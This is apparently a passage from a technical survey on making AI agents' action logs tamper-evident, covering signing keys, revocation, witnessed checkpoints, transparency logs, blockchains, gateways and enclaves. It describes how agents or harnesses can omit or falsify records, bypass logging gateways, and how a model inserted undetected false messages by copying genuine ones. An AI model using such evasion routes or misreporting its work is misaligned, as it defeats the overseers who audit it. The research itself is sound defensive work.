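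If records are lost, a verifier in such schemes may apply the wrong keys to the remaining records because it doesn't know how many are missing. Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, ties each key to the record's sequence number, so the verifier can still check the records after a gap. WinSeal also sends records to a remote server, typically within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds. The MACs reveal any tampering during this interval or during a network failure, while the remote copy preserves the records' contents.

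All four systems use MACs instead of signatures, so they need a trusted auditor who shares a starting secret with the logging system. They also record low-level events such as opening a file, rather than an agent's tool calls and approvals. A harness can apply the same principle by signing each record before it enters any queue and before the agent takes its next step.

### Replacing and revoking keys

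Operators should replace signing keys regularly, even if they don't suspect theft. This limits how long a thief can use an undetected copy, unless the thief can also copy the new key. In Figuera's system, each new key has a new identifier, and the old public key remains available for checking older records. Operators should erase each old private key but keep its public key for as long as they keep the log.

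Revoking a key means declaring that nobody should trust it from a certain time onwards. An operator needs to do this quickly after a theft, but first has to notice the theft. In Ganesan's design, the agent includes a counter in every signed request to a service, and the counter must always increase. If the service receives request 58 and then another request numbered 57, somebody may have copied the key, so the service revokes it. A break in the chain of action records or a failed check of the agent's hardware also leads to revocation.

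After a key is revoked, auditors must decide which of the records it signed are still valid. Rejecting them all would discard good evidence, but accepting every record dated before the revocation would be worse, because a thief with the key can write any date into a forged record.

Figuera proposes using a time that the thief does not control. In this system, the service that the agent calls, such as a bank, signs a receipt and sends it to an outside log, which notes when it added the receipt. If the bank later revokes its key, a verifier rejects every receipt that the log added at or after the revocation time, whatever date the receipt itself gives. Suppose a thief copies the bank's key at 9:00 on Monday, and the bank revokes it at noon on Tuesday:

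| Receipt | Date on the receipt | Added to the outside log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Monday 8:00 | Monday 8:01 | Accepted |
| Forged and backdated | Monday 8:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | Rejected |
| Forged before the revocation | Sunday 15:00 | Monday 15:00 | Accepted |
| Genuine but delayed | Tuesday 11:59 | Tuesday 12:01 | Rejected |

The rule stops the thief from forging backdated receipts after the revocation but, as Figuera acknowledges, not between the theft and the revocation. An auditor might catch the third receipt by asking why it took a day to reach the log. The bank could also set the revocation time back to 9:00 on Monday, if it can establish when the theft happened. Verifiers would then reject the forged receipt and every genuine one from the following 27 hours.

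News of a revocation also takes time to reach verifiers. Figuera's system lists valid and revoked keys in a signed file, and a verifier may rely on a saved copy for up to 24 hours. An auditor who checks a receipt on Tuesday afternoon against that morning's copy would not know if the bank had revoked its key since then. In an important dispute, the auditor should download the current file and check the receipts again.

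## Checkpoints held by outside parties

Secure hardware and forward security protect a log against key theft, but an operator who owns both the log and the key can still edit a record, re-sign the later ones and produce a second, equally valid history. An outside party that holds a checkpoint of the original log can detect the change.

Suppose the invoice firm lodged the Merkle root of its four records with an outside party on Monday evening, and in December changes the payment in record 3 to 4,900 euros. The rewritten log gives a different root:

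```
Lodged on Monday:       H(b12, H(a3,  a4))     record 3 gives 9,400 euros
Computed in December:   H(b12, H(a3', a4'))    record 3 gives 4,900 euros
```

Records 1 and 2 are the same in both versions, so b12 is too. The hash of record 3 changes, and so does the hash of record 4, because record 4 contains a link to record 3.

The firm might deny that a checkpoint's root came from its log, so each checkpoint should carry the firm's signature, the name of the log and the number of records. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual IETF draft, also includes the size and root of the previous checkpoint, so that the checkpoints form a sequence.

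| Who holds the checkpoint | What the operator sends | What comes back | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterparty | The signed checkpoint | At best, a signed acknowledgement | The counterparty has kept it and is not colluding with the operator |
| A time-stamping authority | A hash of the checkpoint | A signed token with the hash and the time | The authority's clock and key |
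| A transparency log with witnesses | The signed checkpoint | A proof that the log contains it, and a root that the witnesses have signed | Enough of the witnesses are honest and independent |
| A public blockchain | A transaction with the root | A place in a block, with a time | Nobody can rewrite the chain, and the sender's address is the operator's |

### A copy sent to a counterparty

The firm could email its signed checkpoint to its auditor or its supplier every evening. If the firm later presents a log with a different root, the recipient can produce the checkpoint the firm signed. A signed acknowledgement from the recipient also protects the firm, because the recipient cannot then claim that the checkpoint never arrived.

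This costs almost nothing, but the recipient has to keep the checkpoints for years. It is also weaker evidence for third parties. The tax office, for instance, would have to consider whether the supplier might have helped the firm disguise the payment. A copy held by the firm's own IT subsidiary adds little, and Mih's draft classifies a witness run by the log's producer as only a replica.

The firm can also equivocate by sending Monday's real root to the auditor and the root of a second log to the tax office. Each checkpoint then matches the log its recipient sees, and perhaps no one is responsible for comparing the two checkpoints.

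### Time-stamping authorities

A time-stamping authority certifies that a piece of data existed at a certain time. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, an IETF standard from 2001. The firm sends only a hash of its checkpoint, so the authority never sees the checkpoint or the records. The authority adds the time and a serial number to the hash, signs the result and returns it as a token. An auditor can check the token years later with the authority's public key, without contacting the authority.

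If the firm rewrites record 3 in December, it can get a token for the new root, but that token will be dated December. An auditor who expects a token from Monday will notice.

Time-stamping prevents a firm from backdating a log, but a firm that plans ahead can still prepare several versions. On Monday it could write two versions and request a token for each. The time-stamping authority does not compare requests, and its tokens do not name the customer. In December the firm could show one version to the auditor and the other to the tax office, each with a genuine token from Monday.

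The auditor also has to trust the authority not to sign a false time. To address this problem, Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) introduced linked time-stamping, in which each certificate contains a hash that depends on the certificates before it, and each customer learns who the next customer was. To backdate a document to Monday, the service would have to fit it between certificates that Monday's customers already hold. Their company, Surety, later printed a weekly hash in the *New York Times* so that anyone with a back issue could check the service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* cites their work as one of the foundations of its own scheme for agents' records.

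### Transparency logs and witnesses

A transparency log is an append-only list that outsiders can read and check with Merkle proofs. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Engineers at Google developed it after intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, in 2011 and issued a false certificate for Google's sites. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Langley and colleagues, 2017), the system is meant to let anyone notice suspect certificates and audit the logs. The logs do not prevent false certificates from being issued, but a website's owner can find them in the logs.

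Checkpoints held by outside parties help only if someone monitors the log. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda writes that transparency logs are useless without monitoring, like backups that nobody ever restores.

The operator of an AI audit log can submit each signed checkpoint to a transparency log and keep the records private. An auditor can then search the transparency log for every checkpoint under the firm's name. If the firm registered two versions on Monday, the auditor will find both. If it registered only one, the tax office can reject the other because it has no entry.

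However, whoever runs the transparency log could show the auditor and the tax office different lists. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, calls this equivocation, meaning that a service gives different readers conflicting proofs about the same position in its log.

Witnesses make this harder. A witness is an outside party that remembers the latest checkpoint it has seen from a log and signs a new one only if it extends the old one. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the exchange:

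1. The log sends the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, a consistency proof and the new checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the size with its own record and verifies the proof.
3. The witness stores the new checkpoint, then returns its own signature with the time.

An operator can also send its own log's checkpoints straight to witnesses, as Mih proposes. Suppose a witness has signed Monday's root for the four invoice records. If the firm submits the rewritten log, the witness refuses to sign because the size is the same but the root differs. If the firm first adds a fifth record, it must prove that the new log contains the original four, which it cannot do. Mih tells witnesses to treat such a failure as evidence of tampering, not as an error to retry. A service that registers checkpoints without comparing them provides evidence only of time,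 much like a time-stamping authority.

One witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*. But the firm could send one version to witness A and another to witness B. Verifiers therefore require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, N out of a fixed group of M. For two conflicting checkpoints to get N signatures each, at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both:

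| Rule | Witnesses that must sign both versions |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 |

Under the 2-of-4 rule, the firm could deceive everyone without corrupting any witness. An example in Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* uses 2 of 3, which also keeps the log working when one witness is offline. The calculation assumes that the auditor and the tax office rely on the same witnesses. If they trust entirely different ones, the firm can show each group of witnesses a different version of the log.

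Relying on witnesses also assumes that they are independent, and few are available so far. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 small witness devices called ArmoredWitness, but all of them depend on the reputation of a single team, TrustFabric. In April 2026 Google, which employs that team, offered other witnesses for testing and staging and was still preparing one for production. Sigsum, a transparency log project, has released its first built-in policy that uses production logs and witnesses.

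The witness protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint for each log. In a dispute about last Monday's records, the auditor needs Monday's checkpoint, so the operator should store every co-signed checkpoint and give the auditor copies. Mih advises witnesses to keep every checkpoint, partly because old checkpoints help expose forgeries made with a stolen key.

Checkpoints also reveal how many records a log contains and how fast it grows. A competitor could use public checkpoints to estimate how busy the firm's agent is. Mih allows operators to add dummy entries to hide this, but does not define how.

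### SCITT and Sigstore in late 2026

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is the IETF's general design for transparency logs. The IETF published the architecture, by Birkholz and colleagues, in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a proposed standard. SCITT extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to any signed statement about a product. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. In SCITT, a receipt is a signed proof of registration, not a record of an agent's action.

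A statement can be a hash, so the firm could register a checkpoint without disclosing any records. The firm can also register the same statement with several services, and a verifier needs to trust only one of them. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an issuer may register only some of its statements, and that the log may not list statements in the order they were signed.

RFC 9943 limits its scope to software supply chains, though it allows other uses. It was still the working group's only finished standard on 23 November 2026, according to the group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. A draft on how programs communicate with a transparency service was with the editors, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider one receipt format on 17 December. The list also had 39 related documents, 15 of them with "agent" in the title. Operators therefore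 have a standard for registering checkpoints, but not yet one for what an agent's checkpoint should contain.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has run a public transparency log called Rekor since 2021. *Rekor v2 GA* announced a cheaper second version, which processes requests in batches and so takes a few seconds to respond. The new version no longer supplies signed timestamps, which users get from a separate time-stamping authority instead. Sigstore planned to add witnesses soon afterwards.

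By July 2026, however, Sigstore had decided to keep the first version as the default for the foreseeable future. The second version requires changes to users' software, and the move to quantum-resistant signatures will require further changes. Users can still choose the second version, which is running in production. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes one tool that uses it by default.

### Public blockchains

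A public blockchain is a log that many independent computers maintain under shared rules, so no single organisation controls it. In Agent Flight Recorder, a system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the operator sends a transaction with the latest batch hash and a hash of the one before. A small program on the chain stores both, along with the sender's address, the batch number and the time of the block, and anyone can read the entry. If the same sender later submits a different hash for the same batch, the earlier hash counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour.

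The block's timestamp gives only the latest time at which the records could have been created, and they may be much older. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* defines the anchor time as the moment when the chain has included the transaction and, if the chain has a separate finality step, made it final. If several agents submit checkpoints at once, their order on the chain may reflect fees and network delays, not the order of the agents' actions.

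Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using a layer-2 network, which handles transactions cheaply and settles them on a main chain. Many of these networks rely on one party to put transactions in order, and that party could delay or refuse the firm's checkpoints. If that happens, the firm can submit them through the main chain instead. Checkpoints already on the chain remain valid.

### Does only a blockchain avoid agreeing on a trusted party?

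Bindschaedler and colleagues claim that, of the mechanisms they compared, only a blockchain works without the parties to a dispute agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. Suppose the firm and its supplier never discussed audit logs. If the firm presents a token from a time-stamping authority that it chose and paid, the supplier may suspect collusion. With a large public blockchain, the supplier does not have to trust any organisation that the firm picked.

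But the supplier still has to know which entries on the chain are the firm's. If the firm never published its address, it could have anchored the 9,400-euro log from one address and the 4,900-euro log from another. The chain would preserve both anchors, and the firm could disclose whichever log suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that each operator must publish its address and its program's location separately, for example in a signed statement. The verifier in their equivocation test already knew which anchors to trust, so the result does not cover a firm that anchors two histories under two identities.

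According to the paper, the parties also need to arrange access to the records and the Merkle proofs. "No prior agreement" therefore applies only to where the operator deposits its checkpoints.

Even on that narrower point, the other mechanisms do not strictly need an agreement in advance. The firm could submit each checkpoint to three time-stamping authorities and two transparency logs, and the supplier would need to accept only one of them in a dispute. The supplier might reject all five, but it might also reject the firm's choice of blockchain, especially a small one that a few participants could control.

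The main advantage of a blockchain is that it replaces trust in a named organisation with trust in a large network. This is more valuable between strangers than between companies that already have a contract and can name a witness in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues largely agree. They consider simpler means sufficient for internal audit, and say that a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also focuses on blockchains but allows other anchors, provided the operator states whom each one requires people to trust.

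The comparison is based on analysis, not experiment. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their own system with and without the blockchain, but did not build a version with a time-stamping authority or a transparency log. An experiment could not have settled whom a supplier should trust, but it could have shown how long each service takes to confirm a checkpoint and how often it fails, which also affects how well the records are protected.

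### The exposure window

Until a checkpoint reaches an outside party, the operator can rewrite the records it covers without leaving evidence outside. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the length of this exposure window as:

```
exposure window = records per batch × average interval between records
```

If the invoice agent writes a record every six seconds and the firm lodges a checkpoint after every 100 records, the window is ten minutes. The first record in a batch is exposed for the whole ten minutes and the last one only briefly. The outside party's response time adds to these times.

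The average can be misleading because agents tend to work in bursts. Without a time limit, a batch of 100 records that has 90 by 5 p.m. on Friday may not fill until Monday.

Late or missing checkpoints lengthen the time in which records can be altered undetected. If the firm skips one, that time grows from ten minutes to twenty. If the blockchain is unreachable for three hours, the agent in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design keeps working, and its records remain exposed until the connection returns. The firm could also deliberately hold back a checkpoint after a disputed payment, edit the record, submit the new root and blame an outage.

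Under Mih's draft, an operator that publishes checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them, so that any witness can detect a late one. It also must not claim outside protection for records added since the last witnessed checkpoint. A late checkpoint does not prove tampering, but the auditor then knows which records to compare with other evidence, such as a bank statement.

Regular checkpoints can also show that a log is still running. Valsorda's server, which stores encryption keys, publishes one a day even when it has no new entries. The witnesses' timestamps also prevent the server from presenting an old checkpoint as the current one.

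Operators can shorten the window for important events. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends anchoring these events immediately and grouping routine ones. The invoice firm could go further and hold each payment until witnesses have signed a checkpoint that covers record 2, the policy check. This would usually delay the agent by a few seconds, and it would prevent the firm from inventing the check after the payment.

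### Lost records

A checkpoint cannot restore lost records, because nobody can compute a record's contents from the 32-byte root hash it contains. A witness cannot restore them either, because it received only checkpoints. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a firm has lost a record or is withholding it.

A checkpoint lets an auditor verify a surviving copy of a record. If the supplier has kept a copy of record 3 with its Merkle proof, the auditor can confirm that the copy matches Monday's checkpoint without trusting the supplier. Operators should therefore store the Merkle proofs with every backup of the records, and keep at least one backup that a failure of the main log cannot affect.

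## Records that were false or never written

A checkpoint commits to whatever the log contained, including false records. If the harness writes "allow" in record 2 although no policy check ran, the signature, the hash chain and the witnessed checkpoint are all still valid. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which John Kelsey, who had designed a forward-secure log with Bruce Schneier, warned that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

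*Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) argues that a wrong log that people trust may be worse than a missing one, because it leads them to confident but incorrect conclusions. In the paper's tests, AI agents exchanged messages through a relay that accepted whatever sender name a message contained, so a compromised agent could pose as the reviewer. An improved relay logged the claimed name beside the identity that the agent had proved with its credentials. This prevents records with the wrong author, but an agent can still send false content under its own name.

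### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

Zhao proves that signing cannot solve the problem of missing records. In the proof, an auditor must decide whether every action of some kind followed a policy, for example whether every payment in March passed a policy check. The auditor applies a rule that reads the available records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

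Two possible histories of the invoice agent show how the proof works:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 9,400 euros, after a policy check | The same payment, plus a second 9,400 euros without a check |
| Signed log | Records 1 to 4 | Records 1 to 4 |
| Latest hash, and the root that witnesses signed | The same in both | The same in both |
| "Every payment passed a check" | True | False |

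A rule that uses only the signed log must give the same answer for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" wrong in history A, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". Outside checkpoints do not help, because the harness never submitted the second payment to anyone.

The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may leave out actions but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records, and that an approval they record under someone's account came from that person. Finally, it assumes that the agent could always have committed one more violation without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.

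The assumption that the audited firm never invents actions is generous to the firm, but dropping it would not help the auditor. The last assumption matters most. A second payment would change a complete bank statement, so the proof no longer applies if the auditor also reads one.

An auditor needs less evidence to contradict a claim than to support it. To contradict it, the auditor needs only one payment that certainly happened and a complete log of policy checks that contains no check for that payment. To support it, the auditor needs independent records that would reveal any violating payment. If the policy requires a person to approve the amount and the recipient, those records must also show that the approval covered both. Zhao presents these conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and has not tested the method in a real audit.

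### A valid hash chain over false records

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source harness for programming tasks, then modified aider to falsify records as it wrote them. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it recorded the model as saying that every test had passed after the change, which the model had never said. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. Signatures would have verified too, because the harness would have signed the false version.

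The paper's survey of sixteen agent frameworks is more informative about current practice than this result, which anyone who knows how a hash chain works could have predicted. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A language model read each framework's source code three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no such record in any framework, and disagreed only on whether one of them deserved partial credit. The survey covers only frameworks with public source code, so it leaves out products such as Claude Code.

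### Whether a reader would notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false log without cryptography. They ran fourteen programming tasks twice on each of five harnesses, then removed, changed or invented one message in each of 115 of the resulting logs. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one in only 57.5% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. A model from another company later reached 61%, so some alterations probably still left slight traces.

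Three language models and twenty people then read the logs, one version at a time.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered logs. The models were much better at identifying the software fault the agent had worked on, which they named in 74% to 91% of runs. A reader can therefore understand a log well without being able to tell whether it is true. All three models also overestimated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

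Missing messages were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek flagged faithful logs more often than incomplete ones. The invented statement about passing tests was easier to detect, and Claude flagged it in all 14 logs when asked the same question. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the statement as the agent's own report every time. Better models may catch more invented statements, but a cleanly removed message may leave no trace to detect.

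### A second writer outside the harness

A second writer is a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the same events. In the test system built by Dai and colleagues, this record is a ledger with two sources, one on each side of the harness:

```
model <---> logging proxy <---> harness <---> programs and files
                 |                                   |
         requests, replies              programs run, files changed
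                 |                                   |
                 +------------> ledger <-------------+
```

The harness has to call the model, and it has to start programs or change files to get anything done. A proxy logs every request to the model and its reply. Separate software logs every program start, every file change and, in the later experiments, every exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. Both write to an append-only, hash-chained ledger, and a public time-stamping authority certifies the ledger's latest hash. Another program copies the harness's own log as the harness writes it, so later edits to that log will also show.

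An auditor then compares the ledger with the log. Messages missing from the log are omissions, and those found only in the log were invented or changed. Simple rules split each log format into messages, and a list exempts text that a harness may legitimately write itself, such as a note that the run has ended.

For the main test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules and exemptions before running three harnesses a total of 84 times with GPT-5.5. They then made 66 altered copies of the logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. It did not wrongly report an invention or change in any of the 84 unaltered logs. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped some of the model's tool calls. Every unaltered log failed when compared with the ledger of another run, which shows that the rules were not so lax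 that any log would pass.

An operator can expect more false alarms at first. In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 altered logs, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs under the exemptions named in advance. Most of these false alarms had one harmless cause, a final tool output that the harness never sent to the model. After further exemptions were added, one false alarm remained. A new log format will probably need similar adjustments before its alarms are useful.

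Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add one false message to each of 100 logs without the comparison detecting it. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text but succeeded in all 35 that copied a genuine message to another place, because the rules checked only whether the message had ever occurred. Somebody could do the same with a genuine "allow" in the invoice log. A stricter rule, under which each message in the ledger can match only one in the log, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

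### A harness that also lies to the model

A harness can falsify the model side of the ledger by sending the model the same false result that it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change a failed test's output to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The harness sent the false result to the model through the proxy, so it entered the ledger too.

The exit codes exposed the false record, because the test program had reported failure when it ended and the other side of the ledger contained that exit code. Comparing exit codes caught all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide, and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. Giving the ledger to a reader was less effective. In two runs where the software was still broken at the end, Claude recognised this from the harness's log alone, but after also reading the ledger, it wrongly concluded that the agent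 had fixed the fault.

The environment side, however, records exit codes but not what programs print, so it would miss a changed figure in the output of a program that succeeded. If that output is the last of the run, the harness never sends it to the model, so neither side of the ledger contains it. The one change that the comparison missed in the main test was of this kind. The comparison also leaves out the prompts that a harness writes, because no second party can confirm them.

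The harness must not be able to bypass the ledger. In the main test, the logging proxy was the only way out of the harness's network, and the harness's database account could not write the proxy's entries. However, the operator controlled the whole setup and could have rewritten the ledger. The model's provider kept its own copies of the 708 model calls, which all matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls, so an auditor cannot always rely on comparing the ledger with the provider's copies.

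All of these runs were programming tasks lasting at most seven minutes. For the invoice agent, the ledger would contain the model's request to pay 9,400 euros and an exit code from the program that contacted the bank, but only the bank can confirm whether the money moved.

### Receipts signed by the called service

In Sello, Figuera's proposed system, the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for what the service received and did. If the invoice firm rents its agent from a hosting company, the firm is the agent's owner and the hosting company is its operator. Figuera assumes that the operator may control the agent, its network connection and all its logs, but does not have the bank's signing key or the owner's decryption key.

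A payment works like this:

1. The firm creates a pair of encryption keys. It obtains an authorization token, a digital pass that lets the agent use the bank. The token contains the firm's public key, and its issuer signs the whole token.
2. The agent sends the token to the bank with a request to pay 9,400 euros.
3. The bank checks the issuer's signature, then makes or refuses the payment.
4. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
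5. The bank encrypts the receipt with the firm's public key and signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. The bank submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

The firm can later reconstruct what its agent did without asking the hosting company:

1. It hashes the token and searches the log for receipts labelled with that hash.
2. It checks each receipt's inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have signed.
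3. It looks up the bank's public key in a signed register, confirms that no revocation applies at the time the log added the receipt, and checks the signature.
4. It decrypts the receipt with its private key.

The hosting company cannot replace the firm's encryption key with its own, because that would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token, so the firm should not let the hosting company issue the tokens. The firm also needs to keep the payment orders, because the receipt contains only a hash of the request unless the bank adds the amount in an optional field. In Figuera's tests, the service created a receipt in under a millisecond.

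Sello protects the owner from the operator better than it protects outsiders from the owner. A tax office that suspects the firm can count the receipts in the log with a given token's label, but needs the firm's private key to read them. Figuera suggests that services could also encrypt receipts for a regulator, but has not built this.

An agent can avoid leaving receipts by using only services that do not issue them, or by acting on its own machine. An owner who finds no receipts therefore cannot tell whether the agent was idle. Figuera suggests that a few chosen services could send regular heartbeat messages, so that a missing one would raise suspicion, but the operator could block these too.

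A service can also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If the agent buys something, the shop and the bank should both issue receipts, so a payment with only one receipt would look suspicious. This works only if at least one of the services is honest. A service can sign an old event again, as if it had happened twice. The owner's software merges identical receipts from the same second, but not later repeats.

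The biggest practical problem is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Figuera says services currently have no reason to issue these receipts. Payment networks could give them a reason by settling only transactions that have receipts.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method that does not need the service's cooperation. The agent's side and an outside notary set up the TLS connection to the service together. Neither can complete it alone, so the agent's side cannot forge a recording on its own. The notary signs a commitment to the contents of the exchange without seeing them. The agent's side can later reveal selected parts to an auditor, who checks them against the notary's signature. This check shows that the exchange took place, but it cannot rule out others, because the agent could have contacted the service without the notary.

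### When the log returns only some of the receipts

Even if every service issued receipts, the owner might not receive all of them. An inclusion proof does not show that the log returned every receipt that matched the search. If the log contains twenty receipts for the firm's token and returns only ten, all ten will pass every check.

A search may miss receipts because the log's operator is withholding them, but it may also miss them for innocent reasons. Sigstore's Rekor, the log that Sello uses, does not index every field of a receipt, so a search by token hash may fail even when the log contains the receipts. The owner may also search a different log from the one the service used.

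Figuera lists three remedies, none of which the current version of Sello includes. The log's operator can sign a statement that the list of matches is complete up to a certain log size. A missing receipt found later would then prove that the operator lied, though the signature can't prevent the lie. The owner can download the entire log and search it locally, which takes a lot of resources but prevents the operator from filtering the results. Services can also submit each receipt to several independent logs, so that all of the operators would have to withhold it to keep it hidden.

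### Gateways that every action must pass

An operator can try to prevent unrecorded actions by sending every tool call through a gateway that writes a record before letting the call proceed. Shaw tested whether such a service keeps complete records during faults. The test covered 70 runs and 155,946 requests, with 13 kinds of faults in the service, its database or other software it depended on. With its normal settings, the service never gave a client a decision that was missing from its log. If it could not write the record, it returned an error instead.

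After such an error, the client's settings determine whether the tool call goes ahead. A client that fails closed blocks the call, while one that fails open makes it and notes in a local file that no decision was available. The product that Shaw tested fails open by default, so an operator who wants to prevent payments without a record has to change this setting.

A record in such a log also does not show that the action took place. In the tests, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and another 4,548 that arrived after two seconds, when the product's own client software stops waiting. The invoice firm still has to match an "allow" from the gateway to a payment on the bank statement.

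Shaw assumes that every tool call reaches the service, which is hard to ensure. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) reports tests of eight arrangements of agents and controls. Of 15 paths for an agent's actions, 5 bypassed every arrangement that lacked a control at the level of the operating system's kernel. Even the kernel-level control missed some actions, depending on which events the operator had set it to check.

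*Governed MCP* (2026) shows that claims of full coverage can be wrong. It describes an operating system whose kernel checks agents' tool calls. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system were checked. A recount found 59 paths, 43 of which were checked, and the author withdrew the claim. The known gaps include six paths through ordinary system calls.

An operator can make a gateway harder to avoid by removing the alternatives. If only the gateway has the bank password and the agent's machine can connect only to the gateway, the agent cannot pay anyone by another route. The auditor still has to trust the operator's description of this set-up or inspect it in person, and the settings may change the next day. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot tell from the log alone that the operator suppressed a single event within a batch.

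### Gateways inside attested enclaves

Running the gateway in an enclave lets an auditor verify some of what they would otherwise have to trust the operator about. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a hash of the enclave's code (the measurement), and the auditor compares it with the hash of the published code.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies this to guardrails, programs that check an agent's inputs and outputs. An open-source wrapper runs in the enclave with the guardrail, loads the developer's private agent, and passes on all of the agent's inputs, outputs and, where relevant, tool calls. With each response, the user receives a signed document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and response. The user can then confirm, without seeing the agent's code, that the response came through the published guardrail.

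*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which protects an entire virtual machine. Omega checks policies in a part of the system that the agent cannot reach, so the agent cannot change or skip the checks. It also creates the log records in protected memory and returns the relevant ones to the user with each result.

| | Ordinary gateway | Gateway in an attested enclave |
|---|---|---|
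| Who could secretly change its code | The operator | Nobody, unless the hardware or its keys have been compromised |
| How an outsider can check the code | By inspecting the operator's systems | By comparing a signed measurement with the published code |
| How an action can still go unrecorded | The agent uses another route | The agent, or a second agent outside the enclave, uses another route |

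Attestation shows which code handled the actions that passed through the enclave, but not that every action passed through it. The invoice firm could run one agent inside the enclave and another outside it, both using the same bank password. The evidence is much stronger if the password exists only inside the enclave and the bank accepts no other. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that stolen attestation keys and hidden channels remain risks, but they consider attestation an improvement because it makes bypassing the recorder technically harder, not just forbidden.

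### Estimating how many actions no log recorded

If no single gateway covers every action, an auditor can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all the logs. Biologists count animals with a similar method, capture-recapture, in which they mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies capture-recapture to agents by comparing their activity logs with a record of the end state (the changes and outgoing messages that remain visible after a run).

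Suppose 60 actions appear in both sources, 20 only in the activity logs and 12 only in the end state. The estimate of the actions missing from both is:

```
12 × 20 / 60 = 4
```

The activity logs contain 60 of the 72 actions visible in the end state, or five sixths, and omit the other 12. They also list 20 actions that are not visible in the end state. If the logs contain five sixths of all actions of this kind too, there were 24, and 4 are missing from the logs. The estimated total is 60 + 20 + 12 + 4 = 96 actions.

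Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions and repeatedly shut down the software that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8% of actions appeared in no log. The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Technical problems had ruled out another 23 runs. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 269 of 300 (89.7%), which is too close to the study's 90% target to be conclusive. Without the end-state record, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the activity logs tended to lose the same actions.

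The estimate can also be badly wrong without warning. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Somebody hiding certain payments could cause this kind of selective loss. The method is therefore better suited to accidental losses, and even when it works, it estimates only how many actions are missing, not what they were.

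## What signing every record costs

Published timings for protecting one agent record range from 48 microseconds to 184 milliseconds, mainly because each test included different work. Signing accounts for little of the difference. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a proposal for signed tokens that show which person authorised an agent's task, cites a figure of under 100 microseconds for checking an Ed25519 signature, and making one usually takes less time than checking it.

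### What each test timed

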